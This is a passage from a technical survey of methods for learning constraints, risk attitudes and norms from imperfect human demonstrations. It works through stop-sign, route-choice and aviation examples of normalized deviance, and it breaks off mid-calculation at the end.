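Glazier and colleagues include accidents in some of their simulated grids by giving each action a 10% chance of failing and producing a random move. Their method accounts for these failures when it predicts how often violations will occur, so it doesn't have to lower the penalty to explain accidental ones. At the threshold that worked best, it almost never marked a constraint that didn't exist, even with few demonstrations.

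But they counted only false constraints, not real ones that the method missed. They argue that missed constraints are a misleading measure, since demonstrations provide little information about places nobody would want to go. That is fair for experts who obey the rules, but when experts break rules, a missed constraint is the more dangerous error, because the system will then be free to break it too.

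### What simulated experts can show

In a simulation, researchers know the true constraint and the cause of every violation. They could create one expert who breaks a limit when the gain is large enough, another who slips at random, and a third whose limit loosens a little after every uneventful trip. They could then test whether a learner can tell the three apart and how many dated recordings it needs. A method that fails this test would probably not work on people.

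Passing it would prove less, because the third expert drifts according to a formula its designers wrote. Simulated experts have no organizational history, so a simulation contains nothing like NASA's flight reviews or the Bedford pilots' better behavior in training unless somebody includes it. The learner may only learn to recognize the designers' idea of drift.

Researchers also can't learn from a simulation which explanation is most common in real data. To estimate that, they could sample recorded violations, interview the people involved, check what those people could see at the time, and compare groups that do the same job under different norms. They could then set the mixture of causes in the simulation to match their findings.

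### Confidence in a shared habit

More demonstrations should increase confidence in an inferred constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets a user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and infers a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. With few demonstrations, the inferred constraint has to be very strict, which lowers reward. It can loosen as demonstrations accumulate, so developers can tell whether they need to collect more.

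In tests of the method on simulated robots at 70% confidence, violation rates fell below 30% during training in every environment except the pendulum, where other methods also struggle. Requiring higher confidence reduced both violations and reward.

The method measures uncertainty that comes from having too few recordings. It doesn't measure whether the experts share a bad habit. Subramanian and colleagues illustrate feasibility as the share of people who would judge a path safe, and their method assumes that the experts' paths are feasible. In a simplified version, suppose that the learner starts with no opinion and counts each recorded driver who rolls through a stop sign as one vote that rolling is safe. After $n$ votes, it can be 90% confident that this share is at least

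$$q=0.1^{1/(n+1)}$$

This gives 81% after 10 drivers and 98% after 100. In a town where everyone rolls through, each new recording raises the learner's confidence that rolling is acceptable. The estimate may be right about local opinion, but the chance of a crash depends on the traffic. The simulated tests could not reveal this problem because they excluded every expert path that broke the constraint.

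### The rule and the point of no return

Even experts who never break a constraint may teach a different constraint from the one they had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver crossing a forest and trying not to hit trees. A driver who never crashes also never gets into a situation where a crash is unavoidable, such as being a few meters from a tree at high speed. The recordings therefore look the same whether the driver was avoiding only the trees or every situation that makes a crash unavoidable.

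Under idealized conditions, constraint inference provably marks both the failure states and the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. Control engineers call this combined set the backward reachable tube, and it depends on the vehicle. A car moving at 20 meters per second needs 25 meters to stop if it can brake at 8 meters per second squared, but 50 meters if it can brake at only 4. A constraint learned from the second car would make the first one needlessly cautious.

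Qadri and colleagues checked the result with about 200 demonstrations from simulated cars steering around a round obstacle. The learned constraints resembled the sets they had calculated separately, and the less agile car had the larger set. The match wasn't exact, partly because the demonstrations didn't cover every position.

Their proof assumes that no expert breaks the constraint, but it suggests what a learner would infer from experts who break a written rule without having an accident. Rules usually keep people well short of the point where an accident becomes unavoidable. An airliner that is slightly off its path at 400 feet does not meet the criteria for a stable approach, yet the crew can usually still land safely or go around. If the recordings include many such landings, a learner will treat those positions as allowed. It will then learn a limit close to where accidents become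 unavoidable, without the margin that the rule was meant to provide.

Luck can move the learned limit even further. Under the definition Qadri and colleagues use, a position is unsafe if the worst possible disturbance, such as a strong gust, could force a failure from there. On a calm day, a pilot can pass through such a position unharmed. Under the maximum-entropy method with hard constraints, a single flight like this marks the position as allowed. Recordings made only on calm days can't show that the pilot was relying on the weather.

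## Measuring how much risk a demonstrator accepts

Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning uses people's choices between safe and uncertain options to estimate how much danger they would accept for a given gain. The main difficulty is that someone who underestimates a danger can make the same choices as someone who accepts it. Constraint inference and average cost budgets don't measure this tradeoff, since constraint inference can estimate how often experts violate a constraint and a budget limits how often a system may do so.

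### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a driver has two routes to work. Route A always takes 10 minutes. Route B usually takes 5 minutes, but on 5% of days a delay stretches it to 60, so it averages $0.95\times5+0.05\times60=7.75$ minutes.

A risk-neutral driver compares the averages and takes Route B. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people choose this way. A cautious driver gives more weight to the bad days, and one way to describe that is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. For costs that vary smoothly, it is

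$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z\mid Z\ge v_{1-\alpha}(Z)\big]$$

where $Z$ is the cost (here, travel time) and $v_{1-\alpha}$ is the threshold where the worst share begins. If $\alpha$ is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and smaller values describe more cautious people. Route B has only two possible times, so its worst tenth contains all the delays and enough ordinary trips to fill the rest:

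$$\frac{0.05\times60+0.05\times5}{0.10}=32.5\text{ minutes}$$

A driver who judges each route by its worst tenth of days should therefore take Route A. But that driver might believe that delays happen on only 0.5% of days.

| Driver | Believed chance of delay | Value given to Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, correct belief | 5% | 7.75 minutes | B |
| Cautious, correct belief | 5% | 32.5 minutes | A |
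| Cautious, false belief | 0.5% | 7.75 minutes | B |

The risk-neutral driver knowingly tolerates the risk. The cautious driver takes it by mistake, because of a false belief, and would switch to Route A after learning the true odds.

Confusing these two drivers would matter when a navigation system chooses a new route. Suppose the system has the correct odds for a route with the same travel times and a 3% chance of delay. Trips on it average 6.65 minutes, but the slowest tenth average 21.5 minutes. If the system had learned from the mistaken driver and classified that driver as risk-neutral, it would choose this route, which the driver would refuse if told the odds.

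### How choices narrow the possibilities

CVaR belongs to a family called coherent risk measures. A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, and it is coherent if it follows four rules:

- If one plan never costs more than another, it can't count as riskier.
- Adding a certain 10 minutes to a trip raises its risk by 10.
- Doubling every possible cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two uncertain costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

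When there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure $\rho$ equals the highest average cost over some set of probabilities, called the risk envelope $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

For the risk-neutral driver with correct beliefs, the envelope contains only the true 5% chance of delay. For the cautious driver with correct beliefs, it contains every chance up to 50%, ten times the true figure, and a 50% chance gives the worst-tenth average of 32.5 minutes. For the cautious driver who falsely believes the chance is 0.5%, it goes up to ten times that, or 5%. The two drivers who take Route B therefore value it equally and would make the same choice however long Route A took.

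A learner can start with every possible chance of delay and use the driver's choices to rule some out. If the driver prefers Route B to a guaranteed 10 minutes, the largest chance $q$ in the envelope must satisfy $5+55q\le10$, so it is at most 9.1%. If the driver still takes Route B when Route A takes 8 minutes, the limit falls to 5.5%. If the driver switches to Route A when it takes 7 minutes, $q$ must be at least 3.6%.

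More choices of this kind would bring the estimate close to 5%. But for a driver who uses CVaR, $q=p/\alpha$, where $p$ is the believed chance of delay. An estimate of 5% could come from a belief of 5% and no caution ($\alpha=1$), or from a belief of 0.5% and a lot of caution ($\alpha=0.1$). Recording more choices between the same two routes would never distinguish these two explanations.

### Following an erratic driver

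*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to study ten people playing a driving game. Each participant used a joystick to follow a car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the leading car randomly chose one of five maneuvers. The dangerous one, a sudden slowdown, had a 2.5% chance each time. Participants knew the possible maneuvers and could see a countdown to the next one, but the researchers did not tell them the odds.

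Some participants fell back just before each new maneuver and closed the gap afterwards, while others stayed close throughout. The researchers used the moments just after a maneuver began, when the leader's behavior was settled for a while, to estimate how much each person valued staying close and driving smoothly. They then used the moments before the next maneuver, when participants didn't know what the leader would do, to estimate the risk envelope. This helps separate a person's goals from their response to uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much of that response comes from their beliefs and how much from their caution.

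The researchers fitted the model to one minute of driving and tested it on another. It predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten participants, by up to about 30%. For one of the other two, its error was more than twice the risk-neutral model's (11.6 against 5.6), and the inferred envelope covered almost every possible set of odds. Averaged over all ten participants, the two models' errors were nearly equal, at 5.85 and 5.96.

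Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, repeated the experiment in a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car had a 30% chance each of doing nothing, speeding up or slowing down, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. They also changed the method to look two maneuvers ahead and allow for imperfect driving. This time the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better for all ten participants, with improvements of 2.6% to 22% and an average of 10.6%.

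The difference in accuracy between the two models' predictions was largest for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind. The inferred envelope gave the leader a 50% to 85% chance of slowing down, far above the true 30%. The two models inferred similar goals, so the better predictions seem to have come mostly from the envelope. For a participant who stayed about three car lengths behind, the inferred probability was close to the true one, and the two models did about equally well.

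These results show that modeling risk can improve predictions, but they don't establish how much danger anyone was willing to accept. The participant who stayed six car lengths back may have known the odds and been cautious, or may have believed that the leader braked more often than it did. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an envelope can represent uncertainty about the odds as well as an attitude to risk. All their participants saw the same sequence of maneuvers, so luck in the leader's behavior can't explain why they drove differently, but they may have drawn different conclusions from what they saw.

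The earlier method also assumes that a person's attitude toward risk stays the same. Majumdar and colleagues note that if a demonstrator changed from cautious to risk-neutral partway through, their algorithm would still classify the person as cautious, because it can't restore possibilities it has ruled out. It would therefore be poor at detecting normalized deviance.

### How safe trips create a false belief

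People who aren't told the odds have to learn them from experience, and a short experience may not include rare dangers. In the joystick game, participants practiced with the erratic leader for one minute, or 30 maneuvers. A participant had about a 47% chance ($0.975^{30}$) of finishing the practice without seeing the sudden slowdown. Someone who then followed closely might have been brave or might have thought slowdowns hardly ever happened.

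A simple psychological model describes how such beliefs change. After each trip, people move their expected travel time $E$ part of the way toward the time $T$ they have just experienced:

$$E_{\text{new}}=E+\lambda(T-E)$$

The learning rate $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far they move. Suppose roadworks close Route A and force a cautious driver to use Route B for 20 trips. The driver starts with the correct average of 7.75 minutes and has a learning rate of 0.1. There is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that none of the trips is delayed. In that case, the expected time falls to 5.33 minutes, equivalent to believing that delays happen on about 0.6% of days. With that belief, the worst tenth of trips averages about 8.3 minutes, so the driver stays on Route B when Route A reopens. A recording of the later trips would make the driver look more tolerant of risk, although the driver's tolerance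 hasn't changed. Safe shuttle flights with damaged O-rings could mislead engineers in the same way.

Bad luck can have the opposite effect. If a risk-neutral driver with the same experience then has a 60-minute delay, the driver's expected time for Route B rises to 10.8 minutes and the driver switches to Route A. In this model, people update their expectations only for the route they take, so the driver never learns that Route B is usually faster. A learner that assumed the driver's beliefs were correct would wrongly infer that the driver is cautious.

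*A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (Sfeir, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses this learning model to analyze a route-choice experiment at the University of Sydney. The experiment is the closest recent human study to the two-route example, although a slow trip meant losing only a few minutes. One route always took 5 minutes. The other had a 60% chance of taking 2 minutes and a 40% chance of taking 7, for an average of 4, but participants knew only that it could take between 2 and 7 minutes.

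Each person made ten choices in a driving simulator, where they drove the route they picked. They made another ten in an online questionnaire, which told them in writing how long their chosen route had taken. The two sessions took place one to two weeks apart, in randomized order. The table shows how often the 83 people in the final sample chose the uncertain route.

| Order of sessions | In the simulator | In the questionnaire |
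|---|---|---|
| Simulator first | 67% | 70% |
| Questionnaire first | 66% | 43% |

Sfeir and colleagues suggest that driving the routes first increased people's "risk tolerance". But the uncertain route was faster on average, so people who had learned its true average had a reason to choose it even if their tolerance hadn't changed. Learning may not be the whole explanation, because the questionnaire also reported travel times, and people who began with it still chose the uncertain route much less often. Perhaps a two-minute trip is more attractive to someone who has to sit through the drive. The researchers also excluded people who took the same route every time, some of whom may have had the strongest attitudes to risk.

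### Separating belief from attitude

The usual solution is to assume that people know the true odds. Rawat and Rust call this assumption strong. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies American football coaches, who must decide on fourth down whether to risk one more attempt to advance the ball. It similarly assumes that their decisions were optimal for some attitude to risk, and finds that they fit a conservative one. But coaches who underestimated their chance of success could look conservative too.

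An experimenter can remove much of the ambiguity by telling people the odds. If a driver knows that Route B has a 5% chance of delay and still prefers it to a route that always takes 10 minutes, then $5+2.75/\alpha$ is less than 10, so $\alpha$ must be above 0.55. That choice rules out a driver who judges routes by the worst tenth of their outcomes.

Varying the stated odds gives a more precise measurement. As the chance of delay rises, a risk-neutral driver should switch to Route A at 9.1%, while a driver who considers only the worst tenth of outcomes should switch at 0.91%, so we can calculate $\alpha$ from the switching point. Changing the odds without telling drivers is less informative, because some will notice the change before others.

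Even people who know the odds may give too much weight to rare disasters. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied this with simulated users who compared the uncertain outcomes of a robot's movements. When the users were sensitive to risk, a learner that allowed for them to misweigh odds and dislike losses more than they liked equal gains inferred their goals better than one that assumed they maximized average value. The experiments are preliminary and don't show which kind of distortion real people have.

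Bets can distinguish drivers who choose the same route. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if Route B is delayed. The risk-neutral driver, who thinks the chance of a delay is 5%, should pay up to $5 for it. The cautious driver, who thinks the chance is 0.5%, should pay nothing, because the worst tenth of outcomes never includes the prize. Singh and colleagues describe a classic experiment that works the same way. People prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mixture, whether red or black wins the prize, and no single belief about the unknown urn can explain both preferences.

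In some tasks, a demonstrator's attitude to risk hardly affects their choices. Rawat and Rust discuss a study that inferred what professional tennis players believed about their chances of winning a game after serving in different directions. The study assumed that servers wanted only to win the game. When the only outcomes are winning and losing, cautious and bold players should both choose the serve they think is most likely to win, so their choices reveal their beliefs. This method is harder to apply to driving, where most decisions involve trade-offs among time, comfort and several degrees of harm.

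Researchers can also ask people how dangerous a situation seems. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 people and six language models. The participants flew a simulated drone through hidden winds, judged how urgently patients needed care, and divided money among investments. In each task they rated the risk from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive.

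They then estimated how each participant's decisions changed as the rating rose. If two people give a situation the same rating but one acts more cautiously, the difference suggests they have different attitudes to risk. If they give different ratings, they may perceive the danger differently. People's attitudes ranged from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive, while the language models' attitudes varied less.

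Of the human studies, this one best separates perception from attitude because it measured both, although it did not infer attitudes from behavior alone. The ratings are an imperfect measure of belief, since a score of 70 isn't a probability and a cautious person may give the same odds a higher score than someone else would. In the drone task, participants gave their ratings after the flight, so the outcome could have influenced them.

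For demonstration data, it would be better to ask demonstrators a more concrete question before the outcome is known. A driver could estimate how many of the next 1,000 trips on Route B would be delayed, and a pilot could estimate how many takeoffs would begin with the gust lock still on. The learner should compare the answers with accident or delay records, because people who have had the same good luck may all give the same wrong estimate.

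## Treating violations as mistakes: imitation from demonstrations of mixed quality

Most researchers who study flawed demonstrations assume that a dataset mixes good behavior with bad, and they try to give the bad part less weight without asking why an expert broke a rule. This approach suits mistakes, and it can work even when only a tenth of the data is good. But every method needs some way to tell which part is good, and most can fail when every demonstrator habitually breaks the same rule.

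### Asking someone to grade the data

Many of these methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrators' actions from the learner's, and rewards the learner for actions that the classifier classifies as the demonstrators'. If the demonstrations are a mixture of good and bad, GAIL imitates the mixture.

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, corrected this with confidence scores. A labeler gives some of the recorded actions a score $r(x)$, the probability that action $x$ came from the best policy. In one of their two methods, a second classifier predicts scores for the rest, and GAIL then optimizes

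$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\Big[\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\log\big(1-D(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is GAIL's classifier, $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\alpha$ is the share of good data. The weight $r/\alpha$ is the only change from ordinary GAIL. If a third of the data is good, an action with a score of 0.9 counts 2.7 times and an action with a score of 0.1 counts 0.3 times.

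In tests on simulated robots, a third of the data came from a fully trained policy and the rest from two partly trained ones. Both methods clearly beat ordinary GAIL with scores on only 20% of the data, though by a smaller margin on a walking task. Adding random errors to the scores did little harm.

The labeler has to recognize good behavior but doesn't have to be capable of it. Wu and colleagues give the example of basketball fans, who can spot a bad play they couldn't have avoided themselves. However, their tests used a classifier in place of human labelers, and its errors were random. Human labelers may share a habit, as Tesla's graders might, and the weights would then preserve it.

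### Trusting the majority

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) introduces RIL-Co, a method that works without labels. It trains two classifiers on separate halves of the demonstrations. Training on its own guesses could make a classifier overconfident, so each one picks out the actions in its half that look least expert and passes them to the other as examples of bad behavior.

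The classifiers use a symmetric loss, in which the penalties for calling an example good and for calling it bad always add up to the same constant. With the method's standard settings, the loss $R$ on the mixed data is then related to the loss on correctly labeled data by

$$R_{\text{mixed}}=\Big(\alpha-\frac{\kappa}{2}\Big)R_{\text{clean}}+\text{constant}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the share of the learner's own behavior that matches the expert's. As long as the factor in brackets is positive, the best classifier for the mixed data is also the best for the clean data. As the learner improves, $\kappa$ approaches 1, so the factor stays positive only if more than half of the demonstrations are good. Tangkaratt and colleagues explicitly assume this majority and describe the assumption as typical for learning from noisy data.

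RIL-Co was tested on 10,000 actions from a well-trained policy and up to 7,500 from five weaker ones, so up to 43% of the data was bad. It outperformed the other methods once the bad share reached about 20%. On clean data, ordinary GAIL tended to do better.

RIL-Co does not tie the "expert" label to good behavior. The formal setup requires experts to earn more reward than non-experts, but the algorithm has no access to the reward and the proof never uses that condition. If 90% of drivers roll through a stop, RIL-Co can treat them as the experts. The majority assumption then holds with $\alpha=0.9$, and the proof's guarantee of recovering the expert's policy applies to the rolling stop.

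A simpler procedure shows when a majority helps. Suppose a learner has 100 recorded approaches to a stop sign and weights each one by the share of approaches that did the same thing. It then recalculates the shares with those weights and repeats. If $f_k$ is the current share of behavior $k$, each round gives

$$f_k^{\text{new}}=\frac{f_k^2}{\sum_j f_j^2}$$

| Demonstrations | Full stops at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
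|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 violations, all counted as one kind | 70% | 84% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90 violations of one kind | 10% | 1.2% | 0.02% | Almost 0% |
| 90 violations of 30 kinds, three of each | 10% | 27% | 80% | 99.8% |

The procedure recovers the rule when there are 30 violations, but when there are 90 that share a pattern, it effectively discards the ten drivers who stopped. In the bottom row, 90 drivers break the rule in many different ways, and the procedure still recovers it because the ten who stopped are the largest group that agrees. So the violation rate alone doesn't determine the result. Scattered slips cancel out even when they are very common, whereas normalized deviance produces the agreement that the procedure relies on. A badly placed sign can also produce agreement, by leading many drivers into the same mistake. The skipped control checks at Bedford were an extreme case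 of the middle row.

### Using the demonstrators' identities

A chess program that learns from recorded games should trust grandmasters more than beginners. It may not know who is good, but it usually knows who played which game. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, used this information in a method called ILEED. It learns a policy and estimates each person's skill in each kind of situation at the same time. For a choice among $|A|$ actions, it assumes that demonstrator $i$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

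$$P_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and the skill $\rho_i(s)$ runs from 0 to 1. An unskilled demonstrator therefore chooses at random. ILEED looks for the policy and skills that make the recorded actions most likely. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included human control of robots and chess endgames, with an average gain of 7% and a maximum of 60%.

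At a stop sign with two options, stopping and rolling, a driver who stops 70% of the time fits a best policy of always stopping and a skill of 0.4, since $0.4+0.6/2=0.7$. A best policy of stopping 70% of the time and a skill of 1 fit equally well, so ILEED needs data from other drivers or related situations to distinguish them. But a driver who rolls 90% of the time can't fit a best policy of always stopping, because even a skill of zero predicts rolling only half the time. This driver could instead fit a best policy of always rolling and a skill of 0.8, in which case a consistent bad habit would be mistaken for competence.

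Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, replaced random errors with a second policy that all demonstrators share. In their method, LEOS-IL, the behavior of demonstrator $i$ is a mixture

$$\rho_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,\rho^{\text{good}}(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{bad}}(s,a)$$

in which only the share of good behavior, $\alpha_i$, differs between people. A network learns to guess which demonstrator an action came from. If Ann acts well 90% of the time and Bob 10%, and both supply the same amount of data, then a good action has a 90% chance of being Ann's. LEOS-IL works backward from such guesses to score each action, uses the scores to re-estimate everyone's $\alpha_i$, and repeats. The scores then serve as the reward for reinforcement learning, while the method keeps refining them with the learner's own attempts.

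Pan and colleagues created the noise by saving a simulated robot's policy early in training and again at the end. Six artificial demonstrators each supplied 5,000 actions from a mixture of the two policies. In one test, the share of actions from the later policy ranged from 10% to 90% and averaged 50%. In the other, it ranged from 5% to 15% and averaged 10%. The table gives the reward the trained robots earned.

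| Robot | Average good share | GAIL on all data | RIL-Co | LEOS-IL | GAIL on good data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50% | 1,387 | 102 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 3,036 | 1,632 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 50% | 77 | 29 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker | 50% | 949 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 10% | 1,440 | 2 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 3,163 | 964 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 10% | 37 | 45 | 195 | 244 |
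| Walker | 10% | 738 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

The correction increased the reward by a factor of about two to five, close to the results achieved when the good data was known in advance. RIL-Co did worse than uncorrected GAIL in five of the eight rows, as one would expect when good demonstrations aren't the majority. ILEED did little better than behavior cloning, and sometimes worse, because a partly trained robot doesn't act at random.

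The 10% test shows that a learner can recover even when a single bad policy supplies 90% of the data. But LEOS-IL depends on differences between demonstrators, which a town of rolling drivers might not offer. If every driver rolled at the same rate, the network would have nothing to learn from. When the demonstrators' share of good actions varied only between 5% and 15%, just 43% to 79% of the actions the network first marked as good were good, though later refinement raised this to between 88% and 99.9%.

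LEOS-IL also relied on information from outside the demonstrations. The data fits equally well if good and bad are swapped and every $\alpha_i$ becomes $1-\alpha_i$, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's driver who wants to crash fits the same recordings as one who wants to arrive. Pan and colleagues resolved this by asking an expert to judge five actions, and found that judging one was enough. The choice of expert is therefore very important, since one of the Bedford pilots might have approved the skipped check and reversed every label. Pan and colleagues also set the number of actions to treat as good to match the true average share, which nobody would know for real recordings.

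### Rankings and examples of what to avoid

People can also compare whole demonstrations instead of scoring actions. T-REX (2019) learns a reward from ranked demonstrations by applying the noisy-choice model to the rankings, so a demonstration with a higher reward is more likely to rank above one with a lower reward. The learner can then outperform all the demonstrators by pursuing that reward further than they did. *SafeMIL* (2025) explains how D-REX, a 2020 successor to T-REX, avoided human rankings. D-REX trains a policy on imperfect demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to it, and treats the noisier versions as worse. This is reasonable if random actions usually do harm. But in a town where everyone rolls through stop signs, D-REX would compare the habit only with noisier versions of it, and would rank the habit first.

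SafeDICE, from 2023, uses examples of what to avoid. It starts with a few demonstrations that someone has labeled as unsafe and a larger unlabeled set. If a share $\eta$ of the unlabeled set is unsafe, the safe behavior is what remains after subtraction:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{d_{\text{unlabeled}}-\eta\,d_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-\eta}$$

Each $d$ describes how often an action occurs in each situation. The subtraction doesn't require most demonstrations to be safe, but the labeled examples must cover every kind of unsafe behavior. If they show only speeding, it won't remove rolling stops. *DexDICE* (2026) reports that SafeDICE exceeded the limit on unsafe behavior in 20 of 38 tasks for this reason. Three methods with access to the true cost of every action stayed within the limit in 30 to 35 tasks but lost some performance. *SafeMIL* and *OSIL* (2026) also learn from a few unsafe examples and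 many unlabeled demonstrations.

A developer who can measure success directly needs the demonstrations much less. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019) let a learner maximize a known reward while staying within a certain distance of the demonstrations, and widened that distance as training went on. The learner uses the demonstrations as a rough guide to where to search, and otherwise follows the reward. For a stop sign, the reward would have to include the danger of a crash, so someone would first have to estimate that danger.

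### Filters that delete emergencies

Robotics researchers have recently often removed bad demonstrations before training. *Learning from the Best* (2026) ranks demonstrations by smoothness of movement. On a two-arm task, training on the smoothest 50 of 300 demonstrations improved success by 16% over training on all of them. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) found that robots did better when trained only on the better half of the data, as ranked by its own quality measure.

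Jerky movement usually indicates clumsiness when a person guides a robot arm, but in driving it can indicate skill. Suppose that five of 1,000 recorded drives include a hard swerve around a child. A filter that drops the roughest 10% would probably remove all five, and a similar filter on pilots' flights could remove the landing on the Hudson River. A driving system trained on the remaining drives might well score higher on ordinary test drives, since so few of them include an emergency, but it would have no example of what to do in one.

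Deleting smaller parts of a demonstration doesn't solve this. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most existing methods judge quality coarsely, such as by whole demonstration. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) removes only the faulty parts, because discarding a whole demonstration over one error wastes useful data. It measures how far each part is from typical good ones, allowing for normal variation. With a single measurement, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If drivers normally brake at 2 meters per second squared, with a standard deviation of 1, an emergency stop at 8 is six standard deviations away and looks like a serious error.

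A filter should compare the emergency stop with what other drivers did when a child ran into the road, rather than with ordinary braking. Where there are too few such cases, a person should review the recording before anyone deletes it. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) labels individual actions with written criticism, which could in principle take the child into account. But its strictest filter keeps only sequences with ten approved actions in a row, so one wrongly rejected swerve would break the sequence.

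### Standards that change over time

ILEED and LEOS-IL both assume that a person's skill stays fixed, so they can't distinguish a growing habit from a stable one. A developer could enter each year of a person's recordings as a separate demonstrator. LEOS-IL would then estimate the good share for each year, and a steady fall in that share would be a sign of drift.

Other methods model the change directly. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, studied how doctors allocate livers for transplant. In their model, doctors weigh several features of a patient and an organ, and the weights change as doctors learn. If $x_a$ lists the features of option $a$ and $w_t$ the weights at time $t$, the noisy-choice model gives option $a$ a probability of

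$$P_t(a)\propto e^{\beta\,w_t\cdot x_a}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means less random choices. The method estimates the whole history of the weights, assuming either that doctors update their beliefs by the rules of probability or only that behavior changes smoothly. Hospitals could use it to check whether a new guideline had changed practice. Hüyük and colleagues also separate what doctors appear to be optimizing at each date from what they ought to optimize, a distinction that most methods omit.

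They tested the method on both simulations and real transplant data. Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed the decisions of the operator who controls water releases from Lake Como, whose aims shifted over decades as outside conditions changed. Both projects applied time-varying methods to real organizational data, but neither set out to detect normalized deviance. They describe a change in priorities without establishing whether it made anyone less safe. Transplant practice, for example, changed partly because medical knowledge improved.

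Later methods make different assumptions about how priorities change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the explanation with the fewest changes of reward. This would suit a company that rewrote a procedure on a known date better than one whose standards slipped a little each month. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps updating its estimate at a constant rate, so it can follow a reward that jumps. But an estimate that moves with the experts doesn't preserve where they started, and neither did NASA's moving limit for O-ring erosion. To detect drift, a developer would have to save the early estimates and compare later ones with them.

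*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) models the demonstrator as still learning, and finds that this usually works even when the model gets the details of that learning wrong. A driver who becomes less cautious after each safe trip is also learning, but may be learning something false.

Even a perfect history wouldn't determine which date's behavior to copy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that when people's evaluations change, a learner ends up with several reward functions and perhaps no single true one.

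### What people do and what they approve of

People sometimes break rules they still believe in, so it could help to infer what a group approves of separately from what it does. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn rules by watching others. Each agent assumes that most others follow shared rules while pursuing their own interests. It considers a rule against taking an easy gain more probable when it sees another agent pass up that gain, and considers a possible rule less probable when it sees an agent break it.

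The agents gathered apples near a river that needed regular cleaning. A newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules and considered 68 possible rules. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. Some of its false rules banned situations that never came up.

The newcomer also failed to learn one real rule reliably. Farmers had to pay apples to the agent who cleaned the river, but they had to chase it to do so and often failed. The newcomer's confidence in this rule averaged only 40%, and it often concluded that no such rule existed. Oldenburg and Tan write that better learners should distinguish an unintended failure to comply from the absence of a norm. Their newcomer would also have trouble learning the British railway shunters' rule, which was real but sometimes impossible to follow.

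In another experiment, new agents gradually replaced the old ones. A ban on taking too many apples survived, but duties such as cleaning the river disappeared. An agent that was unsure of a duty sometimes gave up partway through, which left others with less evidence that the duty existed. Newcomers to a workplace pick up its lapses in a similar way, though here the duties disappeared partly because of how the agents chose which rules to try.

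These agents could not punish each other. Oldenburg and Tan note that a sanction both motivates compliance and provides evidence that a rule exists. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues gave agents a classifier that learned from public punishments which behavior the group approved of (*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, 2021). Both projects used only simulated agents, so neither shows how well the approach would work on an organization's records.

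Some numbers for the stop sign show what sanctions could add. Suppose that other people visibly object to 10% of rolling stops if the town still believes in the rule, and to 1% if it doesn't. A learner sees 90 rolling stops and five objections. This is about 30 times as likely if the town still believes in the rule:

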